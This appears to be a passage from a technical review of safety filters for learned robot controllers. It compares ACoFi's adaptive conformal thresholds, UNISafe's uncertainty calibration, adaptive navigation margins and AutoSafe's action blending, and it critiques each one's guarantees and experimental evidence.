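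It is less certain that the improvement comes from adapting to errors. ACoFi's test is stricter than the fixed one even when q is zero, because it adds (1 − γ_risk) · l. With an l of 5 and the Dubins settings, the proposal needs a score of 0.198, about twice the fixed threshold of 0.1. In SafetyCarGoal2, most of the reduction already appeared at an α of 0.5, where the margin may fail on half of all steps. Huriot and colleagues chose the ε that gave the fixed rule its best balance between safety and goals, but they don't show results for other values. Comparing ACoFi with a version that holds q constant at its average would isolate the benefit of adapting.

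Both experiments also measure safety with the same critic that controls the veto. The safe policy is built to raise the critic's score, so the design partly explains a drop in low-value steps. Huriot and colleagues could have checked safety independently using the simulators, which provided the true distances to obstacles used to train the critic. The results tables don't include collision counts.

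### What the guarantee covers

Huriot and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the critic's value in the next state falls below its predicted lower bound on at most a fraction α of steps. This doesn't limit how often the robot collides. For example, a critic that fails to detect a glass door may give high scores to every action that leads towards it. The scores are still high at the next step, so the recorded error is close to zero and the margin stays small until the robot reaches the glass.

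The guarantee is also an average over time. With a target and a starting α_t of 0.1 and an η of 0.05, the general bound on the gap between the observed miss rate and the target is

(0.9 + 0.05) / (0.05 · T) = 19 / T

after T steps. This is 0.19 after 100 steps and 0.019 after 1,000. Most of this allowance covers the case of too few misses, which does no harm. The same proof limits the excess to 3 / T, so there can be at most 13 misses in the first 100 steps and 103 in the first 1,000. But the proof does not limit how serious each miss is, and a car can crash on the first one.

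The misses can also occur in a cluster. If the critic seldom overestimates safety, α_t rises past 1, where q is zero, and the update has no upper cap. After 900 steps without a miss, α_t would be 4.6. If conditions then changed and every score became too high, there could be about 80 misses in a row before α_t fell back to 1 and the margin began to grow. The miss rate would be 80 in 980 steps, or 8%, which is within the target. The anti-windup term in Simmer, the scheduling method with a PI controller, addresses the same kind of build-up.

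The share α refers to all steps, including those under the safe policy, so it doesn't follow that at least 1 − α of the steps under the task policy will meet the bound, although Huriot and colleagues conclude this. In SafetyCarGoal2 with α at 0.1, the task policy was in control for about 537 of 1,000 steps. If all 100 permitted failures occurred on those steps, the bound would fail on 19% of them.

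In reply to some of these concerns, Huriot and colleagues argue that early errors are useful because they make the filter more cautious than a fixed threshold would be under the same uncertainty. They add that a low critic value doesn't make failure inevitable, since the critic is only an approximation and the agent may still recover. The agent can also carry its error history across tasks that share the same source of uncertainty, so early tasks calibrate the filter for later ones, and ten tasks of 100 steps would count as 1,000 steps.

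Keeping the error history from one task to the next improves average protection over the whole series, but the first task still has the least protection, and the history helps only while the errors stay similar. The Dubins car experiment kept the history across the five goals of each run but included no runs that cleared it after each goal, so it did not measure the benefit of keeping it.

The original guarantee holds only over the long run. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds how far α_t is from its ideal value over shorter periods, even when the size of the change in conditions isn't known in advance. ACoFi uses the original 2021 rule. A larger η also shortens the wait but makes the margin less stable. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 for stock prices, a tenth of ACoFi's value.

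### Errors that the critic cannot reveal

The glass door is an extreme case of a common problem. Critics that use camera images often learn inside a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change after each action. If the world model is wrong, the critic's scores can be consistent with one another and still be wrong about the real world. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) raise this objection to ACoFi and propose a different error signal.

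The filter compares the state the world model predicted with the state it infers from the next camera image. The adaptive conformal rule turns these prediction errors into a radius. The filter then searches within that radius around the next predicted state for the state with the lowest safety value, and bases the veto on that value. A large prediction error therefore makes the agent more cautious only if there is danger nearby. A cap on the radius keeps the search from reaching states that make no physical sense. The radius starts at this cap because there are no observations yet.

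Cao and Bansal trained a world model for a Dubins car on 1,500 trajectories without slippery zones, then tested the idea by adding one that raised the car's speed by half. In their example, the car hit an obstacle with each of the earlier filters, including ACoFi. With the new filter, prediction errors rose as the car entered the zone, and the safe policy steered it away in time. They built this single scenario to expose the weakness, but they also report fewer failures than with earlier filters in robot hardware experiments. Their guarantee again limits how often a prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails.

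### Calibration before deployment

A designer can also calibrate a threshold once, before the robot starts work. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) does this for a limit on uncertainty. Its method, UNISafe, measures uncertainty as the disagreement among five or ten networks that all predict the next state. During training, the critic treats any state above the limit as a failure, so it learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers. The veto still compares the critic's value with a small fixed threshold.

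Seo and colleagues avoid the problem of dependent steps by calibrating on whole trajectories, which can be exchangeable even when the steps within them are not independent. Suppose there are 99 recorded trajectories and both tolerances are 5%. For each trajectory, the method finds the uncertainty level that 95% of its steps stay within. The limit is the 95th smallest of these 99 levels. A new trajectory of the same kind has at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of its steps exceed the limit.

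This guarantee concerns false alarms in familiar conditions and doesn't limit how often the filter misses a new danger. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that it covers one component, not the safety of the whole system.

They also tested how much the exact limit matters. In a Dubins car task where the training data never entered the unsafe area, they moved the limit up and down by 0.3 and measured how well the resulting critic classified states.

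| Uncertainty limit | Safe states classified correctly | Unsafe states classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered by 0.3 | 85% | 96% |
| Calibrated | 93% | 95% |
| Raised by 0.3 | 98% | 43% |

Making the limit stricter lowered accuracy on safe states by eight percentage points and brought almost no benefit. When it was loosened by the same amount, the critic failed to recognise most unsafe states. The calibrated limit was close to this steep drop in detection, which a designer choosing by hand could easily have missed.

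In a second simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Over 1,000 starting positions, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with a similar filter that ignored uncertainty and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe filtered 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the other filter, and left 8% of attempts unfinished, compared with 1%. One variant, which didn't separate missing knowledge from ordinary randomness, had slightly fewer failures (18%) but left 28% of attempts unfinished.

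Huriot and colleagues object that UNISafe can be too conservative because it keeps the agent out of unfamiliar places even when they are safe. ACoFi reacts only when the critic's scores turn out too high, but it has to enter such a situation before it can record an error, whereas UNISafe can turn away beforehand. Neither signal is reliable when the world model's predictions are wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low, as in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, where UNISafe's measure of disagreement stayed low.

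### Margins predicted from the surroundings

The right margin may also depend on where the robot is. A half-metre clearance is reasonable in an open room but can make a doorway impassable. In *Learning Adaptive Safety Margins for Visual Navigation*, Hu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train a critic that predicts the required clearance at each point along a path. One network proposes 16 paths from colour and depth images, and the robot follows the highest-scoring one. The critic therefore ranks whole paths and doesn't veto single actions.

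The required clearance is 0.1 metres plus an amount that a small network calculates from the distance to the nearest obstacle, the rate at which that distance changes and the position along the path. These calculations need an exact map, so they run only during training in simulation. The robot uses a second network, which is trained to reproduce the resulting scores from camera images.

Hu and colleagues ran three tests in simulated homes, with 300 episodes per method in each. In the first, their robot reached the goal in 78% of episodes, compared with 71% for NavDP, a similar method with a fixed margin. In the second, which used a different set of buildings, the rates were 68% and 63%. In the third, the robot trained in the first set of buildings and was tested in the second. It reached the goal in 179 episodes, compared with 171 for the best competing method, a difference that could easily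 be due to chance.

NavDP differs from Hu and colleagues' method in more than its margin, so these results don't isolate the benefit of adapting the margin. Hu and colleagues removed other parts of their critic one at a time but didn't test the full critic with a fixed margin. A test in narrow passages gives more direct evidence. When the robot's minimum safe width was 60% of the passage's width, both methods got through. At 75%, NavDP's fixed margin of 0.5 metres made the robot stop, while the adaptive critic let it pass. At 90%, both stopped.

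The adaptive margin has a weakness, because one term in the training objective pulls the required clearance towards the available clearance. This keeps the critic from rejecting every path through a tight corridor, but it also relaxes the requirement where there is least room for error. Only the floor of 0.1 metres is independent of the surroundings. The experiments report successes and path efficiency but not collisions, so they can't show whether the smaller margins led to more contact with obstacles.

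### Blending instead of a cutoff

With every rule so far, a tiny change in the score can replace the task policy's action completely. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, describe a gradual alternative called AutoSafe. The agent executes a weighted average of two actions:

executed action = (1 − w) · task action + w · safe action.

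The weight w is 0 well inside the safe region and rises to 1 at its boundary. A sharpness setting p controls how suddenly it rises:

w = (exp(p · (1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1),

where m is the remaining safety margin on a scale from 0 to 1. Halfway to the boundary, the safe action has a weight of 38% if p is 1 and 8% if p is 5. At the largest permitted p of 25, it has almost none there and only 8% when nine tenths of the margin is gone, which is close to a hard cutoff.

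Blending helps the task policy learn because its proposed action still affects the executed action until the boundary, whereas an ordinary veto discards it. Random exploration also shrinks as w rises, so the agent tries fewer new movements where they are most dangerous.

In AutoSafe, the agent learns p along with the task policy to maximise the return. When Cao and colleagues moved the goal of a pole-balancing task further from the position that the safe controller aims for, p rose and the safe action had less influence. The agent can learn to delay the intervention in this way, but it can't move the boundary. Cao and colleagues calculate the boundary and the safe controller from a simplified model of the machine, so AutoSafe doesn't depend on a learned safety critic. An error in a learned critic could put the boundary in the wrong place, and their experiments don't test that case.

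They compared blending with a hard cutoff at five thresholds, using the same boundary and safe controller for both. A higher threshold is stricter, and at 1 the safe controller is always in charge. The table gives the average return and number of violations during training over five random seeds, for a simulated flying robot and a four-legged one.

| Threshold | Flying robot, blending: return / violations | Flying robot, hard cutoff: return / violations | Four-legged robot, blending: return / violations | Four-legged robot, hard cutoff: return / violations |
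|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 498 / 1.0 | 143 / 53.6 | 3,485 / 1.0 | 1,559 / 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 564 / 0.2 | 14 / 30.4 | 2,550 / 0.6 | 2,073 / 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 741 / 0 | 18 / 50.0 | 2,015 / 0 | 1,881 / 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 694 / 0 | 23 / 0 | 1,479 / 0 | 1,970 / 0 |
| 1 | 10 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 1,417 / 0 | 1,417 / 0 |

For the flying robot, blending did far better than the hard cutoff at every threshold below 1, and a moderately strict threshold improved both safety and return. For the four-legged robot, each tightening of the threshold lowered the blended policy's return, and at 0.75 the hard cutoff did better. In a blood-glucose task, neither method had any violations, and the hard cutoff earned slightly more reward at every threshold. The benefit of blending depends on the task and seems greatest where abrupt interventions disrupt learning. With the hard cutoff, frequent interventions sharply increased the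 error of the network that estimates future reward.

The paper's main comparison reports no violations for AutoSafe in any of the four simulated tasks. AutoSafe's stated default threshold is 0, but the figures for the flying and four-legged robots match the results for a threshold of 0.5. At the default, each robot averaged one violation per training run.
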